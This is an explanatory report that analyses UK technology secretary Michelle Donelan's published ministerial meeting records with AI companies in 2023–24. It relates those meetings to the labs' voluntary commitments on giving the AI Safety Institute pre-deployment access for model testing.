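# Michelle Donelan's recorded meetings with AI companies as UK technology secretary, 2023–24

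## How did the UK record Michelle Donelan's meetings as technology secretary?

Michelle Donelan, a British Conservative politician, was the first Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, a cabinet post usually called technology secretary. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, appointed her on 7 February 2023, the day he created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). She left office after the Conservatives lost the general election of 4 July 2024, and Labour's Peter Kyle succeeded her.

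DSIT took science and research policy from the old business department and digital policy from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which Donelan had run since September 2022. The digital brief covered AI as well as online safety, telecoms and data protection. Her recorded meetings with large technology companies such as Meta and Google were often about children's safety online or competition law rather than testing AI models.

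The three AI companies that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called "the three labs" throughout. OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, also American, makes the Claude models; former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, based in London. The three chief executives met Sunak together in May 2023. On 1 and 2 November that year, the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (the Bletchley summit), where governments and companies discussed the risks of the most advanced models. The government set up the AI Safety Institute the same month to test such models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Much of the policy argument about the institute concerned pre-deployment access, which means letting an outside body test a model before its release.

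Donelan dealt with all three labs while this was going on. The main public trace of those dealings is a set of spreadsheets.

### The rules

Every quarter, each UK department publishes a transparency return, which lists its ministers' meetings with outside people and organisations. The Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct that a prime minister issues to ministers, requires this. The Code is not a statute, and the prime minister decides the consequences of a breach.

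The same version of the Code was in force throughout Donelan's time at DSIT. The Cabinet Office updated the online edition of the *Ministerial Code* (2010), which is dated by its first publication, on 22 December 2022 and not again until 6 November 2024. Chapter 8 of the *Ministerial Code* (2022) has a section on meetings with external organisations.

The detailed rules are in guidance that the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, sends to other departments. The version of 2 April 2024, *Ministers’ gifts (given and received), travel, hospitality received and meetings* (2024), makes a department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, responsible for the quality of the data and for publishing it on time. Ministers are responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. Departments are also supposed to consider the end user and make the data "meaningful,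 accurate and clear".

That document arrived late in Donelan's tenure, and it is less clear what instructions her officials followed in 2023. At one point the Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament to publish its guidance on these registers and replied that the guidance was internal, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. Published guidance seems to have replaced the internal version around the turn of 2024. The Cabinet Office's *How to publish special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings* (2023), a parallel page for ministers' political aides, links to guidance that applies to data from January to March 2024 onwards. If the ministers' guidance followed the same timetable, officials compiled all of Donelan's 2023 entries under the older, unpublished instructions.

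The Cabinet Office's *Special Advisers Transparency Guidance* (2024) also gives departments three months from the end of each quarter to publish, so information for January to March is due by the end of June. Departments should send a full draft to the Cabinet Office within the first month.

### What counts as a meeting

In another parliamentary answer, also on Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office defined an external organisation broadly, as any group, company, organisation or individual outside government, and said that departments declare all meetings with them. The question was about the line between a meeting and hospitality, which are recorded in different files. For each quarter of Donelan's tenure from April 2023, DSIT's index on the government's open-data site has separate files for meetings, travel, hospitality and gifts, so someone looking for a dinner may have to open the hospitality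 file as well.

In practice, officials used the meetings file to record many events that few people would call meetings. Donelan's rows include speeches, newspaper interviews, a podcast, factory and laboratory visits, and the launch of an all-female sailing team. They also list foreign politicians, such as the American commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, and public bodies, such as the regulator Ofcom.

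### Reading a row

A return has four columns: the minister, the date, the name of the organisation or individual, and the purpose of the meeting. In the file for July to September 2023, DSIT has this row:

| Minister | Date | Name of organisation or individual | Purpose of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | 24/08/2023 | Deepmind | Meeting on AI |

That is the complete public entry for a meeting between the minister responsible for AI and one of the world's leading AI laboratories, ten weeks before the Bletchley summit. DSIT recorded the date, the company and the broad subject, but there is no column for who came, how long they talked or what they said. A reader who wants more has to make a freedom of information request, which is a legal request for documents held by a public body. The body may release the documents, redact them or refuse the request.

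The records also name companies and people inconsistently. Google merged DeepMind with another of its research teams in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, but officials mostly kept writing "Deepmind", so a search for "Google DeepMind" would miss this row. The junior minister for AI appears as Viscount Camrose in one file, Jonathan Camrose in another and Jonathan Berry in the rest.

A return covers every minister in the department, and each row belongs to one minister, so an event attended by two ministers can appear twice. DSIT (2024) recorded a discussion of technology skills on 13 March 2024 under both Donelan and Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, with "Deepmind" in her row and "Google DeepMind" in his. Anyone counting the whole department's contacts with a company, rather than Donelan's alone, has to remove these duplicates first.

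In this report, a *one-to-one meeting* is a row that names a single organisation or person, and a *group meeting* is a row that names several, such as a roundtable. The largest group meeting was the session on frontier AI safety that DSIT held with the trade body techUK on 17 October 2023. DSIT (2024) lists more than a hundred names for it in one cell, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

"One-to-one" means that a row names one organisation. The company may have sent several people, and officials certainly attended some of the meetings. Some officials recorded a roundtable as one row, while others gave each participant a separate row. The return that DCMS (2023) published for January to March 2023 has more than a dozen rows, each naming one organisation, for a single "Roundtable on Skills" held by Lucy Frazer, Donelan's successor as culture secretary. The purpose column shows that those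 rows describe one event, but it is not always so clear. Seven of Donelan's own rows in the same file are dated 22 February 2023, give the purpose as "To discuss the UK's R&D system", and name the Royal Society, the Francis Crick Institute and five other research bodies. They could be seven meetings or one. The number of private conversations may therefore be lower than the number of one-to-one rows.

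### The files that cover her tenure

Six returns list Donelan's meetings as technology secretary. The earliest is the culture department's, which covers her meetings in February and March 2023. DSIT had existed since 7 February, but its own returns start with April to June. The culture department's return also lists the meetings of her junior ministers, including George Freeman, the science minister, even though he had come to DSIT from the business department.

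That file therefore covers two of Donelan's jobs. Her first ten rows date from her last weeks as culture secretary, from Channel 4 on 4 January to techUK on 6 February. One records a meeting on 2 February with C3 AI, an American company that sells AI software to businesses, five days before the post of technology secretary existed. Her first listed meeting in the new job was with the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, on 15 February.

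DSIT's own files cover her meetings from April 2023. In the first, DSIT (2023) listed her meetings up to the start of her leave. The last file to include her name is for April to June 2024, in which DSIT (2024) recorded her final weeks of outside engagements. A seventh file, for July to September 2024, covers a period that includes her last days in office but has no row for her.

| Return | Publisher | Donelan's rows as technology secretary | First and last dates |
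|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | DCMS | 48 | 15 February, 30 March |
| April to June 2023 | DSIT | 25 | 4 April, 27 April |
| July to September 2023 | DSIT | 19 | 1 August, 28 September |
| October to December 2023 | DSIT | 47 | 9 October, 19 December |
| January to March 2024 | DSIT | 36 | 11 January, 13 March |
| April to June 2024 | DSIT | 36 | 15 April, 21 May |
| July to September 2024 | DSIT | 0 | none |

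The total is 211 rows, which cover every subject from Horizon research funding to broadband and include press interviews. A few rows in the first file have the day and month reversed, so for those rows the count relies on their place in the list and stated purpose.

### The gap in 2023 and the silence in 2024

Donelan has no recorded meetings between 28 April and 31 July 2023. She was on maternity leave for most of that time, and Chloe Smith, a Conservative MP and former work and pensions secretary, held the post from 28 April until Donelan returned on 20 July.

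The returns contain no appointment dates, but their entries fit these dates closely. Donelan's last entries before her leave are for Apple, Anthropic and Amazon on 27 April, and Smith's first entry in DSIT's returns is on 2 May. Smith's last entry is on 19 July. Donelan's next, in DSIT's file for that quarter, is an interview with the Daily Mail on 1 August. The gap in Donelan's entries is therefore about twelve days longer than her leave. Parliament was in its summer recess by then, which may fully explain the difference.

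Donelan's leave fell in a busy period for AI policy, so the cover arrangement affects how the record should be read. The three chief executives visited Sunak during the leave. Smith's own entries include meetings with senior figures from the industry, including one on 14 June 2023 that names Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Smith's meetings belong in any account of the department's work, but a count of meetings held by "the Secretary of State" will be higher than a count of Donelan's alone because it includes them.

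Her record ends about six weeks before she left the post. The last rows are media interviews on 21 May 2024 about the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to Bletchley that the UK and South Korea hosted that week. Sunak called the general election on 22 May, and the latest row for any minister in DSIT's file is 23 May. Ministers stay in post during a campaign but mostly stop taking on new official engagements, so this gap is expected.

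The file for July to September 2024 begins with Kyle's meetings on 9 July. Donelan was still in office for the first days of that quarter, but the file has no row for her. Cabinet Office guidance of January 2025 requires a "Nil Return" when a minister has nothing to declare, but it came too late to apply here. The missing row is weaker evidence that she had no meetings to declare than an explicit nil return would have been. However, an unrecorded official meeting with an AI company that week is unlikely, because the election was on 4 July.

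### Where the later records are

DSIT no longer exists, because Andy Burnham broke it up in July 2026, in his first days as prime minister. Civil Service World's headline, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026), described the change as a merger with the Department for Business and Trade, while Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government. Ball's description is more accurate for AI.

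The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). A new AI Taskforce sits beside the prime minister's office. Online safety and telecoms went back to the culture department, which has regained "Digital" in its name. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department.

Ministers' meetings with the three labs about model testing should therefore now appear in the Cabinet Office's returns, and meetings with the same companies about online harms in the culture department's. The older files remain under DSIT's name on the open-data site. When DSIT last updated the index, on 3 July, the latest files covered January to March 2026. The Cabinet Office is now the most sensible place to send a freedom of information request first about one of Donelan's AI meetings, although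 its announcement did not cover what happens to DSIT's old papers.

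## Which AI companies did she meet, and how often?

Donelan's returns list eight one-to-one meetings with Google DeepMind, three with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. She also met several smaller AI developers, including Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. The returns list three one-to-one meetings with Cohere.

The table lists her one-to-one meetings with companies that build or distribute general-purpose AI models. DCMS published the first two rows and DSIT the other sixteen. The purposes are in the officials' words, apart from one corrected misspelling and a shortened entry for 5 February 2024.

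| Date | Company | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | DeepMind | To discuss UK tech and AI sectors |
| 27 March 2023 | DeepMind | Visit |
| 26 April 2023 | DeepMind | To discuss AI |
| 27 April 2023 | Anthropic | To discuss AI |
| 24 August 2023 | DeepMind | Meeting on AI |
| 29 August 2023 | Anthropic | Meeting on AI |
| 9 October 2023 | DeepMind | To discuss AI Safety Summit |
| 9 October 2023 | OpenAI | To discuss AI Safety Summit |
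| 18 October 2023 | Hugging Face | To discuss AI Safety Summit |
| 18 October 2023 | Cohere | To discuss AI Safety Summit |
| 23 October 2023 | Inflection | To discuss AI |
| 22 January 2024 | DeepMind | To discuss the AI Policy |
| 29 January 2024 | Cohere | Visit on trip to Canada - to discuss AI policy |
| 31 January 2024 | DeepMind | Visit on trip to Canada - to discuss AI policy |
| 31 January 2024 | Meta | Visit on trip to Canada - to discuss AI policy |
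| 5 February 2024 | Cohere | Publication of the AI White Paper; AI innovation |
| 22 February 2024 | DeepMind | To discuss AI Safety |
| 6 March 2024 | Anthropic | To discuss AI Safety |

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models, and Inflection was an American start-up with a chatbot called Pi.

### The counting rules

Each row counts once, whether officials called it a meeting or a visit. The eighteen rows are about one in twelve of Donelan's 211 rows as technology secretary.

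A looser definition of an AI company would add five rows, bringing the total to 23. Donelan discussed AI with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients, on 20 April 2023, and twice with the cyber-security company Darktrace that September. In 2024 she met SambaNova, which makes AI chips, and visited Wayve, which develops self-driving software. The main business of these companies was not the large general-purpose models that the Bletchley summit was about.

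The big technology companies are hard to classify. Amazon has five rows for one-to-one meetings, but none mentions AI in its stated purpose. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, has no row for a one-to-one meeting with Donelan. The count also leaves out rows that name a person but not their employer.

Four more of Donelan's rows, for 9 March, 18 October and 18 December 2023 and 19 February 2024, are missing the organisation's name in some copies of the returns and have the purpose in the name column instead. This looks like a copying error. Copies of the return that DSIT (2024) published for its senior officials' meetings have the same gaps, including two in rows with the purpose "Discussion on government digital and technology policy priorities". UKTN's *IBM, Scale AI, Deep Science Ventures* (2024), a news article based on the officials' return, lists Google among the companies that had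 that discussion, but the faulty copies have no Google row with that purpose. The official files therefore probably include the missing names. The original CSV files, which DSIT lists on the open-data site, could confirm this.

The table assigns none of the four rows to a company. Three have purposes other than AI: the Online Safety Bill, the digital markets bill, and tech policy together with Google's presence in the UK. The other row, for 18 October 2023, matters more because its purpose is listed only as "DSIT business" and Donelan met two AI developers that day.

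### DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

DeepMind's London base probably explains much of its lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco. Two of DeepMind's eight rows are a little unusual, as one is a visit and the other is a stop on Donelan's Canadian trip. Without them, DeepMind would still have twice as many rows as Anthropic.

Donelan has only one recorded one-to-one meeting with OpenAI, which is surprising given that she was the minister responsible for AI and ChatGPT had made OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world. The meeting was on 9 October 2023, the same day as one of her DeepMind meetings, and had the same purpose.

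The low figure for OpenAI counts only Donelan's own meetings. Officials could do a lot of business with a company without her, so the figure does not mean that OpenAI had little contact with the government. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, met OpenAI on 1 March 2024, according to DSIT's return for officials. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, met Google DeepMind in January 2024.

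Anthropic's three meetings with Donelan were far apart. More than six months passed between the second, on 29 August, and the third, so the records show no one-to-one meeting with Anthropic in the two months before the Bletchley summit. The company may well have discussed the summit with Donelan on 29 August, nine weeks beforehand, but officials described that meeting only as "Meeting on AI".

Only the last two rows in the table list "AI Safety" as the whole purpose. None of the eighteen rows comes closer to mentioning model testing, which the companies had by then made promises about.

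### Meta's two kinds of meeting

Meta makes the Llama AI models, but it also owns Facebook and Instagram, and most of its meetings with Donelan were about social media. The records contain six entries for one-to-one meetings with Meta, and only the one on 31 January 2024 has AI as its stated purpose.

Four of the Meta rows concern online safety. The meeting on 13 September 2023 covered online safety and digital competition, and DSIT described it as "regular engagement with tech". Online safety came up again on 7 December 2023, on 6 March 2024 with the home secretary, and on 15 April 2024, when the purpose was child protection. The sixth row is a visit on 28 March 2023 for which officials gave no topic. Counting every Meta row as a meeting with an AI company would misleadingly rank Meta second, ahead of Anthropic.

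### Group meetings

Adding group meetings brings DeepMind to ten rows and OpenAI to two, but leaves Anthropic at three.

OpenAI's second row and one of DeepMind's come from the techUK session on 17 October 2023. The long list of participants also includes Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Stability AI, a British company known for image generation. Anthropic is not on the list. With so many organisations present, being listed is weak evidence that a company had any real exchange with Donelan.

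DeepMind's other recorded group meeting was the skills discussion of 13 March 2024. Most of the other participants were universities and research funders. They discussed how to attract talented students to the UK, which has little bearing on AI safety.

The row for 13 November 2023 seems to cover a whole trip to the United States. DSIT listed Google, Meta, YouTube, Microsoft and Amazon in one cell with Stanford University and a medical centre in Texas, and gave AI and online safety as reasons for the visit. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the row. *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, reported that Donelan also gave a speech to the Family Online Safety Institute and visited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. The row doesn't name either organisation, and it doesn't show which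 companies discussed AI with her, which discussed children's safety, or whether she met them separately.

Some roundtable entries list no participants, but a junior minister's entry for the same event sometimes does. Donelan's row for 13 May 2024 reads only "AI Roundtable with Viscount Camrose", on the coming Seoul summit. Camrose's row in the same DSIT file, with the same date and subject, lists ten organisations, including the Royal Society, the Future of Life Institute and Accenture. The two rows almost certainly refer to the same event, and none of the three labs is listed.

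### When the meetings happened

Donelan met five AI developers one-to-one between 9 and 23 October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The records give the summit as the purpose of four of those meetings. Until then she had met only DeepMind and Anthropic, usually within a few days of each other.

She had another cluster of five one-to-one meetings between 22 January and 5 February 2024, two with DeepMind, two with Cohere and one with Meta. Three took place in Canada. The purpose listed for the last, on 5 February, includes "the publication of the AI White Paper", which presumably means the government's response to its consultation, because the white paper had come out the previous March. The timing of her meetings therefore followed her travel and the regulation timetable as well as the summit.

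Donelan opened the summit's first plenary session, as Connected by Data noted, but the records list no meetings for her on 1 or 2 November, so the summit doesn't add to the count.

She has no recorded one-to-one meetings with any of the three labs after meeting Anthropic on 6 March 2024. DSIT's file for April to June lists ten one-to-one meetings or visits with technology companies. Four of the ten, with Meta, Apple, Amazon and Google, were about protecting children online, the most common topic. The other six were another meeting with Amazon, meetings with Spotify about the digital markets bill, Adobe about "AI safety technology" and the software company Sage, and visits to Wayve and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

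Donelan's record before the Seoul summit looks quite different from her record before Bletchley. In the eleven weeks before Seoul, she had no recorded one-to-one meeting about AI with any company in the table, though her junior ministers did. Saqib Bhatti met Google DeepMind on 15 April to discuss "AI opportunities and AI safety", and Camrose met Stability AI on 19 April to discuss regulation and the summit.

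### Chloe Smith and Peter Kyle

These totals exclude Chloe Smith's meetings during Donelan's leave. Smith's only one-to-one meeting with any of the three labs was with Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 14 June 2023, "To discuss AI". She met Debbie Weinstein of Google the next day about DSIT's priorities, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, on 28 June about AI. DSIT also recorded an AI roundtable on 1 June with fifteen companies, including Hugging Face and Stability AI but none of the three labs.

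Smith's entries as acting technology secretary omit her most important meeting with the labs. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a news story, records that she joined Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives on 24 May. She has no entry for that day, and her other entries show no meeting with the heads of OpenAI or DeepMind.

Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, seems to have met technology companies more often than she did. Stacey and Milmo (2025), in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, counted 28 meetings in six months between Kyle and people close to or representing the sector, nearly 70% more than Donelan had. That implies sixteen or seventeen for her over a similar period. Their count includes companies such as Apple and Amazon, so it is much broader than the table above and does not show that Kyle met the three labs more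 often.

### Researchers, unions and charities

Donelan also discussed AI with research and industry groups. Records list a one-to-one meeting with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, on 28 March 2023, the day before the government published its white paper on AI regulation. She also discussed AI that day with techUK and Coadec, which represents start-ups.

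Two roundtables included more critical voices. On 29 August 2023, the day of her second Anthropic meeting, she met eight organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions. On 24 January 2024 she discussed AI regulation with seven research organisations, four of which had attended the August meeting. The newcomers included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. No union attended the January meeting.

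Academics had fairly good access to Donelan. Her records list two one-to-one meetings with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety that came out of the Bletchley summit. They met on 17 October 2023 and 23 April 2024, which gave him one more one-to-one meeting than OpenAI. A third entry with his name, on 16 May 2024, is for an interview with The Times. In Canada, Donelan also visited three research institutes, including Mila in Montreal, which Bengio founded.

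Unions are almost absent from Donelan's recorded meetings. The TUC appears only once, at the August roundtable, and no union has a recorded one-to-one meeting with her on any subject. Charities had more access to her on children's safety than on AI. On one day in April 2024, she had separate recorded meetings with the NSPCC, a children's charity; the Molly Rose Foundation, which works on suicide prevention; and the campaign group Smartphone Free Childhood.

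### Did companies dominate the preparations for Bletchley?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the AI summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) sets out their case. It was written for Connected by Data, which coordinated the letter with the TUC and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" and objected that the companies building the most advanced systems were also shaping the rules for them. They described civil society's involvement as "selective and limited" and wanted more attention to existing harms, such as automated dismissal from work and unfair profiling for loans.

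Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* named Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, among the critics who signed. Chloe Smith had met Goldstaub in June to discuss AI.

The next day, the government published its own account, *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement*, which addressed the letter's complaint but was not a direct reply. Officials wrote that they had worked with six partners so that "the widest range of domestic voices were heard", and called the result "truly inclusive". The partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. Connected by Data put the number of events at 24. In its chair's summary after the summit, the government again pointed to these conversations with "a broader group of participants".

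Some of this was real consultation. On 12 October, the British Academy held a private roundtable with DSIT on AI for the public good, one of four official events meant to inform the planning (British Academy, 2023). Camrose's row for it lists participants including Citizens Advice, the Institute for the Future of Work and many academics. But none of the six partners represents workers or campaigns for people harmed by AI systems, the groups that the signatories said were missing.

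The meetings data mostly support the critics on this narrower point. In October 2023 Donelan had one-to-one meetings with five AI developers, and no row that month names a union or a digital rights group. She also heard from people outside the industry when she held a roundtable with think tanks and attended a Royal Society workshop on 25 October. Camrose's meetings were weighted more heavily towards companies. DSIT recorded 24 one-to-one meetings he had about the summit between 20 and 30 October. Twenty were with companies, including Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral. The other four were with the consumer group Which?, UKBlackTech, the researcher Natalie Byrom and Connected by Data itself, which he met on the day it released the letter.

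"Closed" was too strong a word for the summit, though. Amba Kak attended both days as a civil society representative, and the AI Now Institute, which she runs, had signed the letter. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she warned government leaders and AI executives at Bletchley about the "dominance of a handful of private actors".

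## What did the labs agree about access to their models, and how do the meetings fit?

In 2023 the British government announced three times that leading AI companies would cooperate with it on safety: after the prime minister's meeting with three chief executives in May, in a speech in June, and at the Bletchley summit in November. The May announcement did not mention access to models. No published text from that year seems to have a company's signature on it.

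### May and June 2023

Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reported that Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May. The UK government published a joint statement the same day, in which the chief executives agreed to help the government's approach keep up with the technology and to "work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce", a new team that had an initial £100 million and later became the AI Safety Institute. They also discussed voluntary safety measures the labs were considering.

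Nineteen days later, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that the three labs had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The aim was to help build better evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. He didn't name the models, set a date or say that "early" meant before release, and a lab could give "priority" access to a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

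The June promise is therefore the prime minister's account of what three companies had told him. Some later press accounts date it to the May meeting and say Sunak got it from the chief executives in person. If so, the joint statement left out the meeting's most important result.

### The Bletchley statement

On 2 November, the summit's second day, a group of governments and companies discussed testing. The UK, as chair, published the outcome in a statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. It also lists eleven governments, counting the European Union as one.

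The statement is cautiously worded. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged the need to assess new models both before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments planned to build their own testing capacity and to share results where it was safe. All the participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice, but no company committed to giving a particular model to a particular body, and the statement is unsigned.

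In a passage that matters for the dispute that followed, governments recognised their growing role in ensuring that models "developed within their countries" are tested externally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies, so a strict reading favoured American testers. The statement also preserved the responsibilities of governments in countries where the models are deployed, so it did not exclude the UK, but it gave the new AI Safety Institute no clear claim to access American models.

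The UK government (2023) was less cautious in its press release that day, which announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". "Agreed" is a fair description of their support for the general principle that governments should have a role in testing, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean a deal on access.

### What Donelan told Parliament

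When Donelan gave evidence to the Commons science committee on 13 December 2023, its chair, Greg Clark, asked why the government had no AI bill planned. She answered that a law took about a year to pass, while the next set of models would arrive within six months, and that the government had meanwhile secured a "landmark agreement" on pre-deployment testing. In effect, the government was relying on voluntary access instead of legislation.

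Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, then passed on a worry he had heard from academics at Harvard, that a small group of people with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan disagreed. As proof, she said that the companies had "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement at Bletchley Park" and had published their safety policies when she asked, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The companies did act voluntarily, but they had "signed up" only in the loosest sense.

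Donelan was more careful about the testing itself. Six weeks after the summit, Rebecca Long Bailey, another Labour MP, asked whether it had begun. Donelan replied that the institute had evaluated some earlier models but not the next generation, which was "not ready to be evaluated yet". It was therefore too early to tell whether the arrangement worked.

Donelan also told the MPs that she regularly met the leading AI companies and their leadership teams. By that date her returns listed eight one-to-one meetings with the three labs, including five with DeepMind and one with OpenAI, so "regularly" is reasonable for DeepMind but generous for OpenAI.

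Her message had changed by 6 February 2024, when she told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the institute was "already testing the models" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). She would not give a "running commentary" on which ones, because some of the information was commercially sensitive. Her answer left open whether companies had already released those models.

### How much access did the institute get?

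In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute pre-deployment access. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the report in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models before release and that the commitments seemed to have fallen through. In March, Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model then available to the public.

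The companies gave Politico different reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was working with the institute on how governments might test models, but called the idea "very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies having to satisfy each country separately. He said Meta's main relationship was with the American AI Safety Institute. Clark was describing a practical problem that more work might solve, while Clegg was disputing whose job the testing was. The Bletchley passage about models developed within a government's own country gave Clegg some support.

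The British institute, AISI, gave a more positive account in May. It said it had tested one frontier model before deployment, as the chancellor had announced in the Budget, and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies since Bletchley. It did not name the model, but if Politico was right, it was presumably one of DeepMind's. The institute published results that month for several other models, but those were already available to the public.

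The Commons science committee agreed with the critics. Its 2024 report found that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, according to Rowe's article *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused, and they regarded refusal as a breach of the Bletchley agreement. Refusal certainly breached the agreement as ministers had described it, but it is doubtful that it breached the published statement.

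### Do the dates support a link?

The table lists each promise with Donelan's most recent one-to-one meeting with any of the three labs. It also includes the agreement on AI testing that the UK and the United States signed in April 2024.

| Event | Date | Her last one-to-one meeting with a lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives meet Sunak | 24 May 2023 | Anthropic, 27 April 2023 | 27 days |
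| Sunak announces access | 12 June 2023 | Anthropic, 27 April 2023 | 46 days |
| Bletchley testing statement | 2 November 2023 | DeepMind and OpenAI, 9 October 2023 | 24 days |
| UK–US agreement | 1 April 2024 | Anthropic, 6 March 2024 | 26 days |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Anthropic, 6 March 2024 | 76 days |

Donelan was on maternity leave when Sunak announced the labs' promise in June. Her meetings with DeepMind and Anthropic on 26 and 27 April, just before her leave, could have helped secure it. But OpenAI made the same promise, and she had no recorded one-to-one meeting with OpenAI until October. Chloe Smith's meeting with Amodei came two days after the announcement, too late to have contributed. Sunak announced the promise himself, so it was most likely arranged through No 10.

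The case for a link looks stronger before Bletchley. DSIT gives the summit as the purpose of both of Donelan's meetings on 9 October, and she would have had good reason to raise testing. But the full list of companies weakens that case. Only four of the ten in the testing statement are listed by name as having a one-to-one meeting with her that October: DeepMind, OpenAI, Inflection and Amazon. The stated purpose of Amazon's meeting was just "DSIT business". Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft joined the statement without a listed one-to-one that month, and Mistral and xAI had met Camrose instead. Hugging Face and Cohere discussed the summit with Donelan, but neither is in the statement. Companies clearly did not need a one-to-one meeting with her to join, and officials could have settled the wording with all ten without her.

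Donelan is more likely to have personally obtained the promise to publish safety policies. She told the MPs that she had asked the companies to do this, and that they did. The October meetings would have been a natural time to ask, but she could equally have asked by letter, and the purpose column doesn't show which she did. Publishing a policy is also much easier for a company than handing over an unreleased model.

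The two meetings DSIT listed as about AI safety, with DeepMind on 22 February 2024 and Anthropic on 6 March, seem the most relevant to model access. Anthropic had released Claude 3 two days before its meeting, and Donelan may have been pressing the company over access. In June, Anthropic announced that it had given the institute its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release.

That sequence is consistent with Donelan having persuaded the labs, but contact between the labs and officials or institute staff explains it at least as well. Clark described his company as working directly with the institute, whose staff would have had to settle the practical details whatever Donelan said. Senior officials such as Emran Mian were also in contact with the labs. "AI safety" could also cover research, regulation or the coming Seoul summit.

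DeepMind had by far the most meetings with Donelan and was also the first to give access to its models. Its London headquarters could explain both facts, and three companies are too few to separate the effect of the meetings from the effect of location.

Donelan's meeting with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, is the closest match in the record between a meeting and an agreement. They met on 20 February 2024 "to discuss collaboration on AI, including the AI Safety Institute", and on 1 April they signed an agreement on testing large language models, the trade magazine Computing (2024) reported. The meeting was probably one step in work already under way. Donelan had told the MPs in December that the two governments were working "in lockstep", and two weeks before the meeting she told the Lords about £9 million for joint work with the United States. The labs were not parties to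 the agreement, so it isn't evidence that any of them promised anything.

Donelan told the Lords that she had just co-signed a memorandum with Canada on computing power. None of the entries for her Canada trip in the meetings file mentions computing power, the memorandum or a Canadian minister. If the file can omit a signed agreement between two governments, it could easily omit an informal promise from a company.

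### Seoul and the later tests

At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including the three labs, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The text was more specific than the Bletchley statement about what companies would do themselves, but weaker on access for the British institute. Companies were to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate".

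In practice, access improved anyway. After Anthropic's June announcement, the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December, by which time Donelan had left office. AISI later listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. The AI minister, Narayan (2025), said in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 and that the testing was voluntary. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Lords that before releasing their models, developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with many of the weaknesses AISI found.

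In 2025, the government published signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda were not legally binding, and they covered economic growth and public services as well as security research.

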